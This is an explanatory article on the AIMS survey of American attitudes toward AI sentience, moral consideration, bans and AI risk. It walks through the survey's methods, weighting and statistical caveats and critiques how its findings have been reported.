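# The AIMS survey: what Americans think about AI sentience and AI risk

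## Who runs the survey and how it works

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is a repeated survey of US adults about artificial intelligence. It asks respondents whether AI systems have minds, how people should treat an AI that can suffer, how dangerous AI is, and whether the world should ban some kinds of AI development. The Sentience Institute, a small nonprofit in New York City, ran the first round, or "wave", in late 2021 and further waves in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In mid-2023 it also gave a different sample a separate questionnaire on AI risk, regulation and language models, called the 2023 supplement.

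### The institute and its researchers

Jacy Reese Anthis and Kelly Anthis co-founded Sentience Institute in 2017. It mainly studies the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks matter morally. The institute's *Our Perspective* traces the idea to Lecky in 1869 and Singer in 1981, and describes the circle as a series of rings, with full consideration at the centre and almost none at the edge. The staff want every sentient being in the innermost ring, where its own interests would count in full, though a chicken, a person and a program would not all need the same treatment. They are broadly utilitarian and prioritize the very long run, which is one reason they care about AI. Digital minds would be easy to copy, so there could one day be enormous numbers of them.

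Donors pay for the work. In its 2021 summary, the Sentience Institute reported spending $109,825 in the year to date, nearly 90% of it on research, and asked for another $90,000 in donations. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists $80,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and $50,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as of July 2022.

The people who measure public sympathy for AIs also hope it will grow, and they say so openly. One of their stated goals in 2021 was to learn where to put their own resources. If the public proved much more hostile to AI rights than they expected, they might study where the hostility came from. Their hope for a particular result seems a good reason to read the wording of the questions closely, and to value outsiders' ability to check the data.

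Janet Pauketat, a social psychologist who had studied collective emotions in social movements at Princeton, led the project, according to the Sentience Institute press release *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*. She designed the 2021 survey with Anthis, Ali Ladak and Jamie Harris. Ladak trained in economics and cognitive science, and Anthis is a social scientist who wrote a book on ending animal farming. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis ran the main 2023 and 2024 waves, and Pauketat and Anthis wrote the 2023 supplement.

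### Why 2021, and where the questions came from

The institute worked on farmed animals for its first three years and added artificial sentience as a second focus in late 2020. Its researchers then reviewed the academic literature on the moral consideration of artificial entities, found 294 relevant works, and concluded that it lacked empirical social science. The survey was one of their attempts to provide such research.

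Data collection ended by 31 December 2021. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine raised the possibility that the company's language model, LaMDA, was sentient, and in November of that year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) could therefore compare opinion before and after both events.

In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", the creation of artificial systems with experiences of their own. His call partly inspired the survey's questions about bans. Other questions draw on work about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering, another nonprofit, had described three ways someone might deliberately cause such suffering: out of sadism, as retribution, or as a threat to extract concessions. The researchers turned each into a statement for respondents to consider: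 whether sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy hurting them, whether it is right to shield them from vindictive punishment, and whether it is wrong to blackmail people by threatening AIs they care about. They adapted the measure of support for activism from the institute's own survey on animal farming.

### What respondents read

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) lists the definitions that respondents saw. The questionnaire defined "robots/AIs", the term it used throughout, as "intelligent entities built by humans", present or future, with or without bodies. Its examples were robots, problem-solving computer programs and virtual copies of human brains. It defined sentience as the capacity for "positive and negative experiences", such as happiness and suffering.

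Respondents who agree that sentient AIs deserve respect are judging beings defined as able to suffer, and they may think that no such beings exist or ever will. The researchers did not define some other terms, including "moral circle" and "welfare", and they acknowledge that some respondents may have misunderstood them.

The 2021 questionnaire had six parts:

1. moral consideration of AIs
2. social integration, which covers threat, subservience and how connected AIs are to humans
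3. forecasts about a future with sentient AIs
4. moral consideration of animals and the environment
5. psychological tendencies, such as a readiness to see human qualities in machines
6. demographics

Respondents answered the first two parts in random order, then the others in the order above. Their forecasts about a world full of sentient AIs therefore could not influence their answers on moral consideration or threat.

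Pauketat and colleagues analysed many statements individually and also averaged the answers to related statements into indices, since an average over several questions is usually more stable than a single answer. "AS" in the index names stands for artificial sentience.

| Index | Items | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|
| AS Caution | 3 | Global bans on developing AI sentience, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids |
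| Pro-AS Activism | 9 | Legal rights, welfare standards, limits on labour and experiments without consent, joining a demonstration |
| AS Treatment | 6 | Respect, inclusion in the moral circle, the wrongness of torture or of re-programming without consent |
| Malevolence Protection | 3 | Sadism, retaliatory punishment and blackmail |
| AI Moral Concern | 11 | Concern for eleven kinds of AI, from factory robots to exact digital copies of human brains |
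| Mind Perception | 4 | Emotions, feelings, analytical thought and rationality in current AIs |
| Perceived Threat | 3 | Possible harm to oneself, to people in the USA and to future generations |

Two of these measures are easy to misread. AS Caution covers more than worry about sentient AI, because two of its three items propose bans involving altered or hybrid humans, which someone could support without any view on machine feelings. Still, answers to the three items tend to go together. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 for them across 2021 and 2023. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a set of questions move together, with a maximum of 1. Mind Perception, which has an alpha of 0.82, averages four ratings from 0 to 100, and only two of them concern feeling. A respondent who gives current AIs 80 for analytical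 thought, 80 for rationality and 0 for both emotions and feelings still scores 40.

### Finding the respondents

The research company Ipsos recruited the sample online through its own iSay panel and others, including Dynata and Disqo. These are opt-in panels, whose members signed up to take surveys and can differ from a random sample of the population in ways that the usual corrections miss. Ipsos set quotas for age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income so that the sample would resemble the census. The researchers also used an attention check to catch people who click through without reading.

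In 2021 Ipsos had trouble finding enough people to fill some quotas, and the researchers raised the number at which recruitment would stop. The sample's income and education levels still did not fully match the census. The researchers corrected the remaining differences with raking, which adjusts each respondent's weight until the sample matches census totals on several traits at once.

An example with 100 people shows how the weighting works. They match the raw 2021 sample, which was 54% women and 22% people aged 18 to 34, but their split among the four sex and age groups is invented. The targets are 50% women and 30% under 35, which are round numbers close to the census. The first step adjusts for sex by giving each woman a weight of 50/54, or 0.93, and each man a weight of 50/46, or 1.09. People under 35 still make up only 22% of the weighted total, so the second step multiplies their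 weights by about 1.36 and everyone else's by about 0.90.

| Group | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 35 | 10 | 1.48 | 14.8 |
| Women under 35 | 12 | 1.26 | 15.2 |
| Men 35 and over | 36 | 0.98 | 35.1 |
| Women 35 and over | 42 | 0.83 | 34.9 |

Age now matches its target, but the share of men has fallen to 49.9%. The computer repeats the two steps until both traits match their targets. For AIMS, it does the same with six traits.

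Weighting has a price. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on a few individuals, and the sample carries less information than its size suggests. The design effect expresses this loss. A common approximation, for weights that average 1, is the mean of the squared weights, which comes to about 1.04 in the table above. In the 2021 wave the design effect was 1.308, so the 1,232 respondents were worth

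1,232 / 1.308 ≈ 942

equally weighted ones. The 95% margin of error for a percentage near 50 is then

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 942) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 points either way. Without the correction it would have been 2.8. This margin covers only the luck of the draw, and treats the panel as if it were a random sample.

The later samples needed less weighting than the 2021 baseline. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports a design effect of 1.05 for 1,169 respondents, which gives an effective sample of 1,109. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a design effect of 1.07 for the 1,099 people in the main 2024 sample, which gives an effective sample of 1,023. One likely reason for the difference from 2021 is ethnicity, since 75% of the unweighted 2021 sample was White, compared with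 61% in 2023. Comparing two waves combines their errors, so a percentage near 50 has to move by a little over 4 points between 2021 and 2023 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This threshold applies to a single question chosen in advance, and it rises when someone looks through dozens of questions for changes.

Anthis and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier wave, so AIMS can track changes in the population but not in individuals. If support for a policy rises by 4 points, the results don't show whether 4% of the public started supporting it, or 20% started while 16% stopped. But because no one takes part twice, the results aren't affected by any change in opinion caused by spending an earlier session thinking about AI suffering.

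The questions also stayed almost the same. The only change in 2023 was to two questions about how many years it will take for AIs to become sentient and for their welfare to become an important issue. In 2021 respondents typed 0 for "never" and -1 for "already happened", and in 2023 the researchers swapped the codes.

### Agreement and "no opinion"

For most statements, respondents chose one of six answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or "no opinion". The scale has no neutral midpoint, so anyone with a view has to lean toward agreeing or disagreeing. Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says (acquiescence bias).

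When the institute reports that a certain percentage "agreed", it adds together "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree", and it leaves the people with no opinion out of the total. This makes a real difference. The best-known item reads "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." Pauketat (2022), in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, gives 57.68% agreement among those with an opinion, and 16.86% with none. As a share of everyone asked, support was

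0.5768 × (1 − 0.1686) ≈ 0.48.

In 2021, about 48% supported the ban, 35% opposed it and 17% took no position. Supporters were therefore a majority of Americans with an opinion, but not of all Americans. The published percentage leaves out people who took no position, and the smaller sample widens its margin of error to roughly 3.5 points.

In 2021, an average of about 15% of respondents answered "no opinion" on the caution items, 18% on activism and 17% on treatment, but only 11% on perceived threat. On the matching questions about animals, the rate was 4%. People seem to have found it easier to judge whether AI might hurt them than what they would owe to a sentient AI.

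For the indices, the researchers handled "no opinion" answers differently, scoring them 4, between the three levels of disagreement (1 to 3) and the three levels of agreement (5 to 7). Someone who agrees with the ban on AI sentience (6), strongly agrees with the ban on AI-enhanced humans (7) and has no opinion on hybrids (4) gets a caution score of 5.67. Pauketat and colleagues argue that dropping people with no opinion would shrink the sample, and could bias it if those people differ from everyone else. The drawback is that having no opinion counts the same as being exactly between agreement and disagreement, so an index average can be close to the middle while the percentages for its items look lopsided.

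### Preregistration and open data

Before collecting data in 2021, the team preregistered the study by filing its hypotheses, methods and planned analyses with the Open Science Framework, a public repository. Preregistration makes it harder to search the answers for a striking result and then claim the study was designed to test it. The team updated the plan in December 2021, while the survey was still running, to account for the recruitment trouble. They also predicted each result, giving a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the true figure. When they missed, their predictions were usually too low. They preregistered the later waves and the supplement too.

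Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2022) released the first data on 21 March 2022 as *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) 2021*. They published the raw and cleaned answers with their own predictions, and put the questionnaire and analysis code on the Open Science Framework. The current version of the dataset extends to the main 2024 sample. Readers can use the individual answers to recalculate the published figures, for example to change the weights or include "no opinion" in the total.

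## What the main questions found in 2021 and 2023

In 2021, 74.9% of Americans with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48.3% wanted to include them in the moral circle and 37.2% supported giving them legal rights. Most people also agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans, so they seem to have seen respect as compatible with subservience.

Support for protecting sentient AIs varied considerably from one statement to another. Pauketat and colleagues found more support for safeguards in scientific research than for the claim that re-programming a sentient AI without its consent is wrong. Respondents opposed torturing sentient AIs, but few would consider joining a demonstration against mistreatment. Respondents saw AI as more of a threat to the country and to future generations than to themselves.

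### What the forecasters expected

The researchers predicted 77 results and gave an 80% range for each. Their ranges contained 53 of the results, compared with the roughly 62 expected if they had judged their own uncertainty well. They guessed too low on 18 of the others and too high on 6.

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, made the same kind of mistake. Pauketat asked them five of the questions over two weeks in March 2022, after the fieldwork but before the data came out. Between 30 and 47 people answered each question.

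| Question | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sentience could ever be possible | 38.6% | 27–51% | 34.8% |
| Ban the development of AI sentience | 24.4% | 13–38% | 57.7% |
| Grant legal rights to sentient AIs | 14.8% | 8–25% | 37.2% |
| AI welfare is one of the world's most important social issues | 3.7% | 1.5–7% | 30.3% |
| AIs may harm future generations | 65.7% | 53–78% | 69.2% |

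The forecasts were close on the questions about possibility and harm, but far too low on public support for bans, rights and welfare. If people with no opinion are included in the total, the three results fall to about 48%, 32% and 27%, still far above the forecasts.

The welfare item is a reason for caution about the others. It is hard to believe that more than a quarter of American adults in 2021 really considered AI welfare one of the most important social issues in the world. Some of them probably agreed because the statement sounded kind, or because they tend to agree with statements. Pauketat and colleagues considered this possibility but were reassured by the high agreement with less sympathetic statements, such as those on threat and subservience. But a habit of agreeing would raise agreement with those too. Respondents' low willingness to demonstrate is better evidence that they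 distinguished between statements.

### Which AIs, and compared with what

Respondents also rated how much moral concern they should show for eleven kinds of AI. Exact digital copies of human brains received the most and AI video game characters the least. In between, the 2023 ratings for animal-like companion robots, human-like retail robots and exact digital copies of animals were statistically indistinguishable. This is a little surprising, since an exact copy of an animal's mind seems much more likely to have feelings than a retail robot. Ratings tended to be higher for AIs that respondents saw as more connected to humans, which they indicated by choosing between pairs of circles.

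These differences between kinds of AI were modest. In 2023 they accounted for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. Most of the rest came from differences between respondents, some of whom gave high ratings to nearly everything on the list.

The differences between sentient AIs, animals and the environment were much larger. The survey used the same two statements for all three, one on including them in the moral circle and one on their welfare as a leading social issue. Animals and the environment scored well above sentient AIs in both waves. In 2023, which of the three a statement was about explained 25% of the variation in responses to the first statement and 29% to the second.

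People who were more concerned about one group tended to be more concerned about the others, and in 2021 vegans gave sentient AIs more consideration than meat-eaters did. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that moral concern may spill over from animals to AIs. But the same correlation would appear if some people care about more things in general, or agree with more statements.

### What had changed by 2023

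The second wave ran in April and May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release. The last three rows of this table describe the raw samples, and the others use census weights.

| Measure | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% | 71% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AIs | 37.2% | 38% |
| Some existing AIs are sentient | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Median years until AIs are sentient | 10 | 5 |
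| Have had a conversation with an AI | 16% | 20% |
| Have talked about AI with family or friends | 25% | 29% |
| Own a robotic or AI device | 30% | 29% |

None of the changes in the first four rows was statistically significant after correction. The share of respondents who believed some AIs were already sentient barely changed, despite the Lemoine affair and the release of a chatbot that could discuss its own feelings.

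Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices across the two waves and found nine significant changes. In 2023, Americans felt more threatened by AI, perceived more mind in current systems, and thought sentient AI within 100 years was more likely than in 2021, when the average estimate was 60%. They also showed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots and reported more exposure to stories and information about AI. Within mind perception, the clearest rise was in AI's perceived capacity to think analytically. People who had watched a chatbot write essays could reasonably rate AI as more analytical without believing that it felt anything.

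Two of the nine changes overlap, because the mind perception index includes the question on analytical thought and each is counted separately.

### Two accounts of the same data

Pauketat and colleagues' 2023 report describes opinion as "largely consistent" with 2021 and notes slight, non-significant falls in support for protecting sentient AIs. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, instead reports that mind perception and moral concern for AI welfare "significantly increased". A forum post by the researchers, *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary*, also leads with the increases. All three use the same two main waves of the survey, and mostly the same people wrote them.

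Part of the difference lies in which questions they emphasize. "Moral concern" refers to the ratings of eleven kinds of AI, which generally rose. The declines were in agreement with statements about what sentient AIs deserve and which policies should protect them. Someone in 2023 could feel somewhat more concern for a companion robot than a similar person did in 2021, yet be somewhat less willing to support welfare standards for sentient AIs.

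The rest of the difference is probably statistical. With 93 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five "significant" changes even if opinion had stood still. Pauketat and colleagues therefore applied a false discovery rate correction. The standard version ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest, then compares the result in position k with

0.05 × k / 93.

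A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed. For nine results to pass, the ninth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 × 9 / 93, or about 0.005. With these sample sizes, a percentage near 50 would have to move by roughly 6 points to meet that threshold, compared with a little over 4 points to pass as a single question chosen in advance.

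The threshold for significance also depends on how many comparisons a researcher includes. A rise in moral concern with a p-value of 0.01 would not be significant as the tenth-smallest of 93 p-values, where the threshold is 0.0054, but it would be as the third-smallest of ten, where the threshold is 0.015. A paper that tests only a few indices can therefore report a significant rise that would not be significant if every item were tested, and both analyses can be correct.

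The two accounts agree that mind perception increased, and the increase looks well supported. The evidence for a general rise in moral concern is weaker. In the longer list of comparisons, Pauketat and colleagues singled out a significant increase for only one kind of AI, animal-shaped companion robots.

In the conference paper's abstract, Anthis and colleagues state that mind perception and concern had increased, then cite the one in five adults who thought some AIs were already sentient and the 38% who supported legal rights. Each figure had risen by less than one point since 2021, so they are good evidence that such views were fairly common in 2023, but not that they were spreading.

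The fall in respect, from 74.9% to 71%, could be a real decline or chance. If about 17% of people had no opinion in each wave, the drop is around 1.8 times its standard error, which would give a p-value near 0.07 even if this were the only question tested. The correction for testing many questions was designed to limit false alarms, but with samples of this size it will also hide some true changes of 3 or 4 points.

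Support for banning the development of AI sentience also rose between 2021 and the main 2023 wave, but the increase was not statistically significant. The 69% that Anthis and colleagues report for 2023 comes from the supplement, so it is not directly comparable to the 57.7% from 2021.

### Sentient AI in five years?

The survey's most quoted forecast is that sentient AI will arrive in five years, which was the median guess in 2023.

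Pauketat and colleagues write that the expected time until sentient AI "shortened by 3 years" between 2021 and 2023, but the medians they give, 10 years for 2021 and 5 for 2023, differ by five years. They also state that the change was not statistically significant, while the forum summary simply reports that Americans expect sentient AI sooner.

The median excludes respondents who answered "never" and counts "already" as zero years. In 2021, 23.7% of respondents said in a separate question that AI could not possibly be sentient. If the same share answered "never" in 2023, the median describes the other 76% of adults, and half of that group is 38% of all adults. Since 18.8% of adults thought sentient AI already existed, only about 19% would have expected it to arrive within the next five years. The median therefore does not show that half of Americans expect sentient AI by 2028.

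The codes for "already" and "never" were swapped between 2021 and 2023, which may also have affected the trend. In 2021, 0 meant "never", so anyone who typed it to mean "already" (zero years from now) was left out of the median. In 2023, 0 meant "already", so anyone who typed it to mean "no chance" was counted as believing that sentient AI had arrived.

Both mistakes would make forecasts seem to get shorter between 2021 and 2023 even if nobody had changed their mind, because the first removes short forecasts from the 2021 data and the second adds false ones in 2023. Anyone can check how often people made these mistakes by using the dataset that Pauketat and colleagues maintain to compare the years people typed with their answers on whether sentient AI exists now or ever could.

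People also favor round numbers when they guess dates. If many answers cluster at 5, 10 and 20 years, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one cluster to the next.

The coding problem doesn't affect the question about the next 100 years, where the increase was significant. So between 2021 and 2023, Americans probably came to see sentient AI as more likely. There is much weaker evidence that they halved their estimates of how long it would take to arrive.

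### Does the questionnaire assume that AI can be sentient?

Most respondents in 2021 did not firmly believe that AI could ever be sentient. When asked whether it was possible, 34.8% said yes, 23.7% said no and 41.5% were not sure. Yet many of the survey's statements were about what sentient AIs deserve. A respondent might reasonably infer that the researchers expected such AIs to exist, and answer accordingly.

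The forecasts give some sign of this. If the 23.7% who ruled out AI sentience had all given it a zero chance of arriving within 100 years, everyone else would have needed to average about 79% to produce the overall figure of 60%, although more than half of them were unsure that it was possible at all. It seems likelier that many people answered each question without checking it against their other answers. Pauketat and colleagues concluded that framing matters, since the yes-or-no question drew much more doubt than the numerical ones.

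The researchers concede that the survey "likely implied" that artificial sentience was possible, and that some people may have supported sentient AIs in principle without supporting rights for AIs in general. But they point out that respondents who found a statement irrelevant could choose "no opinion". They also preferred direct statements to hypothetical ones because people might understand a hypothetical differently as the technology changed, which would make the survey waves hard to compare.

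The second part is a good defence of the trends, since any bias from the wording should be about the same each time. It is a weaker defence of the percentages in any one year. Someone who firmly believes that machines cannot feel may be reluctant to answer "no opinion", and may find it easier to agree that a being that could suffer should not be tortured. The 75% who supported respect were probably endorsing a principle about beings that can suffer, and few of them may have had any existing machine in mind.

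### Who holds these views

To see who was more sympathetic, the researchers ran regressions, which estimate how strongly each trait is associated with an attitude when the other traits are held constant. In the 2021 data, owning a robotic or AI device did not significantly predict moral consideration or forecasts, but exposure to "AI narratives" predicted five of the six indices of moral consideration and seven of the nine forecasts. Pauketat and colleagues concluded that stories and information may shape opinion more than owning a device does.

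Their measure of exposure doesn't quite support this. It averages answers to two questions, one about how often people read or watch material about AI and one about how often they interact with AI or robotic devices that respond to them. Someone who talks to a voice assistant every day but never reads science fiction would get a middling score for exposure to narratives. The data instead support a contrast between using or following AI often and merely owning a device. The direction of influence is also unclear, since people who already care about AI have more reason to read about it.

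The finding on device ownership also depends on the analysis. When Pauketat and colleagues combined the 2021 and 2023 waves in their paper on world-making, device owners gave significantly higher answers on four of six forecasts before correction for multiple comparisons, but on none after correction. The differences were about 0.10 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. There may be an association that was too small to detect in the 2021 sample alone, but it would have little practical importance.

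In 2021, belief in "techno-animism", the idea that artificial beings can contain a spirit, predicted moral consideration more strongly and consistently than the tendency to see human qualities in machines. People who thought that those close to them believed AIs can't have feelings showed more moral concern for AIs and more caution about developing AI sentience. The researchers measured this perceived belief with a single question. They could make little sense of the result and declined to interpret it.

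In 2021, the caution index did not correlate with moral consideration. It correlated with perceived threat, which in turn correlated with the view that AIs should be subservient. Some of the 57.7% who supported a ban on AI sentience may have wanted to prevent machines from suffering, but as a group, more cautious respondents were no more sympathetic to sentient AIs than less cautious ones. After the 2023 wave, the researchers examined whether fear of AI reduces moral concern for it.

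### An imagined future

In one part of the questionnaire, respondents pictured a future in which sentient AIs are widespread and rated six statements about it from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Pauketat and colleagues analysed the answers of all 2,401 respondents from both waves. They took the term "world-making" from social psychologists who argue that imagining a future is the first step toward producing it.

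| In this future world, to what extent… | Average |
|---|---|
| are AIs used as subjects in scientific and medical research | 3.43 |
| are AIs exploited for their labour | 3.25 |
| is it important to reduce the percentage of unhappy AIs | 3.05 |
| is AI welfare an important social issue | 2.94 |
| is advocacy for AI rights necessary | 2.93 |
| are AIs treated cruelly | 2.79 |

Respondents more strongly expected people to use sentient AIs than to treat them cruelly. The researchers interpreted this as a prediction that current trends will continue, with AI doing work and replacing animals in laboratories. However, all the averages are fairly close to the midpoint of 3, where people might also put a slider if they can't clearly picture such a world.

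Perceiving more mind in current AIs, a stronger tendency to anthropomorphise, and liberal politics each predicted higher answers to all six questions. Techno-animism predicted answers to five of them. All the variables together explained 40% of the variation in answers about whether rights advocacy would be necessary, but only 12% of the variation in answers about labour exploitation. People who felt more threatened by AI expected more cruelty and saw less need for advocacy.

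Pauketat and colleagues suggest that recognizing a mind in AI leads people to think about how it will be treated, and perhaps to act to prevent a bad future. That could explain why the same respondents expected both more mistreatment and more need for advocacy. But the survey measured mind perception, anthropomorphism and the forecasts with sliders, so the pattern could also arise if some people drag every slider further to the right. The anthropomorphism questions, such as how far the average robot has consciousness, also overlap heavily with mind perception (the correlation is 0.68), so they may not measure a separate trait.

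Respondents' views of the future changed little after ChatGPT's release. Respondents in 2023 rated AI welfare and the reduction of unhappiness about 0.1 points lower than those in 2021, and neither difference was statistically significant after the correction.

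## The 2023 supplement on risk, slowing AI and bans

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported on its early signatories. The main AIMS questionnaire had nothing on pauses or human extinction, so the Sentience Institute wrote a separate one.

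Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults for the supplement between May and July 2023 and reported the results in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. They used the same panels and weighting as in the main wave, but they asked about risk and safety before moral consideration and removed the word "sentient" from the statements they borrowed. Both changes affect any comparison with the main wave.

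### Pace, danger and trust

Asked about the pace of AI development, 48.9% of respondents answered "It's too fast", 30.0% "It's fine" and 18.6% "Not sure". Only 2.5% thought it was too slow.

Among those with an opinion, 72.4% agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world, and 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Even so, 57.2% thought humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems.

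Respondents had much less faith in the companies. Only 23% trusted the creators of language models to put safety over profits, while 49% did not and the rest were unsure. Only 27% trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. Yet the Sentience Institute notes that governments came last when respondents rated their trust in six parts of the AI ecosystem, including companies, engineers and training data. Many people who wanted the government to slow AI down evidently had little trust in the government.

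### Slowing down and banning

Most respondents supported slowing AI through public campaigns (71.3%) and government regulation (71.0%). Majorities also supported each of the five proposed bans.

| Proposed ban | Main 2023 wave | 2023 supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Sentience in AI | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | not asked | 64.4% |
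| Artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | not asked | 62.9% |

The statement about sentience had the same wording in both questionnaires, but support for it was eight points higher in the supplement. Anthis and colleagues give the later date, the different surrounding questions and random variation as possible reasons. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain the gap, which is roughly three and a half times its standard error if about 15% of people in each sample had no opinion. Support was also about five points higher for each of the other two repeated bans.

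The surrounding questions seem a more likely cause of the difference than a change in opinion. Respondents considered the ban alongside statements about protecting AIs that can suffer in the main wave, and alongside statements about AI escaping human control and killing everyone in the supplement. Opinion could still have moved in the few weeks between the surveys, since the Center for AI Safety published its widely signed statement on extinction risk at the end of May.

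In the abstract of their conference paper, Anthis and colleagues write that people "became more opposed to building digital minds" and give the supplement's figure, rounded to 69%. Opposition rose by less than 4 points between the two main waves, but comparing the supplement's figure with the 2021 figure makes the rise look like about 12 points.

### What people thought of language models

Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much current language models have each of 14 capacities. The average rating was highest for thinking analytically (57.7) and being friendly with humans (51.4), and lowest for experiencing emotions (32.7) and having feelings (31.9). Seeking power (44.1) and self-awareness (41.1) fell in between.

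Language models scored about 4 to 9 points lower than "robots/AIs" in general on all four capacities that also appeared in the main wave. Perhaps the broader term lets people picture the most impressive machine they can imagine.

Pauketat and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, and found three groups. Friendliness was in the same group as rationality and analytical thought, and had almost no connection to the group containing emotions and feelings. Power-seeking was grouped with having motives and choosing goals. The researchers worry that people could come to treat AIs as capable social partners while denying that they feel anything, and use that denial to justify mistreating them. That worry is reasonable, though the group for feelings is based on only two very similar questions.

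The Sentience Institute reports that 10% of respondents said ChatGPT is sentient, 53% said it is not and 37% were not sure. In the main wave, almost twice as many (18.8%) had said that some existing AI is sentient, so many of them were probably thinking of another system.

Three statements began "If a large language model develops the capacity to suffer". Of respondents with an opinion, 67.9% agreed that we must avoid causing unnecessary suffering, 56.9% that we must pay more attention to the models' welfare, and 50.4% that we must respect their personhood. Almost a third rejected even the mildest statement. Some of them may not have believed that a language model could suffer.

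### Forecasts for terms nobody defined

Respondents also guessed how many years it would take to create the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first human-level AI and the first artificial superintelligence. The researchers deliberately left all three terms undefined. The institute's post *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives the share of respondents at each extreme.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Already exists | Will never happen |
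|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2 years | 34% | 2% |
| Human-level AI | 5 years | 23% | 4% |
| Superintelligence | 5 years | 24% | 3% |

Researchers usually take AGI to mean a system that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, so people should not expect it three years before human-level AI. Similarly, fewer people should think that superintelligence exists than that human-level AI does. Many respondents may have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI in general, which already existed.

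The two-year median, like the five-year forecast for sentient AI, depends heavily on the people who thought the milestone had already been reached. Since 34% said AGI already existed, only about another 15% had to expect it within two years to produce that median. These answers are weak evidence about when the public expected any particular technology, but they suggest that few people thought advanced AI was impossible.

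### The effect of one word

Ten statements about how to treat AIs appeared in both the 2023 main wave and the 2023 supplement, but the supplement omitted the word "sentient" from them.

| Statement (shortened) | All AIs | Sentient AIs |
|---|---|---|
| They deserve respect | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| Damaging them without consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| Support welfare standards | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| Re-programming them without consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% |
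| Include them in the moral circle | 36.2% | 44.6% |
| Grant them legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% |
| Support campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% |

Across all ten, agreement was about 12 points higher for sentient AIs. Respondents seem to have noticed the word "sentient" and thought it mattered morally. But much of the sympathy did not depend on it. More than a quarter of people with an opinion supported legal rights for AIs in general, and the researchers' definition of AIs includes "computer programs that solve problems".

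However, the two versions went to different samples, in questionnaires with different themes, so this was not a randomized experiment. Answers to identical statements about bans differed by 5 to 8 points between the same two surveys, so a questionnaire focused on danger may also have reduced sympathy for AIs. The word itself may therefore account for less than 12 points. The gap on exploitation was small and could easily be chance, which suggests that the focus on danger didn't lower every answer by much.

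### Agreeing with both sides

The supplement contains one direct check on acquiescence bias. Respondents rated a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI and an otherwise identical statement opposing it. The share who agreed was 71% for the first and 37% for the second, which adds up to 108%.

Suppose the same people had an opinion on both statements. Let *s* be the percentage who consistently support regulation, *o* the percentage who consistently oppose it, *a* the percentage who agreed with both statements, and *d* the percentage who disagreed with both. Then

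s + a = 71,  o + a = 37,  s + o + a + d = 100.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives a − d = 8, so at least 8% agreed with both. Consistent supporters were therefore at most 63%. A common correction averages the 71% who agreed with support and the 63% who did not agree with opposition:

(71 + 63) / 2 = 67.

This balanced estimate in effect counts half of the inconsistent respondents as supporters. A clear majority favored slowing AI through regulation by either figure, so acquiescence doesn't overturn the result.

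The tendency to agree could matter more for the five bans, because none of them had a reversed version. People may be more inclined to agree when they have never thought about a subject, such as data centers for training smarter-than-human AI. In its 2017 survey on animal farming, the Sentience Institute left most statements unreversed to avoid confusing people, and acknowledged that this might have been a mistake.

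### The pause, and what other pollsters found

The researchers also repeated a question from YouGov (2023), which had polled 20,810 adults on 3 April. Respondents were given a description of the open letter, including its more than 1,000 signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 69% in the YouGov poll and 69.1% in the supplement.

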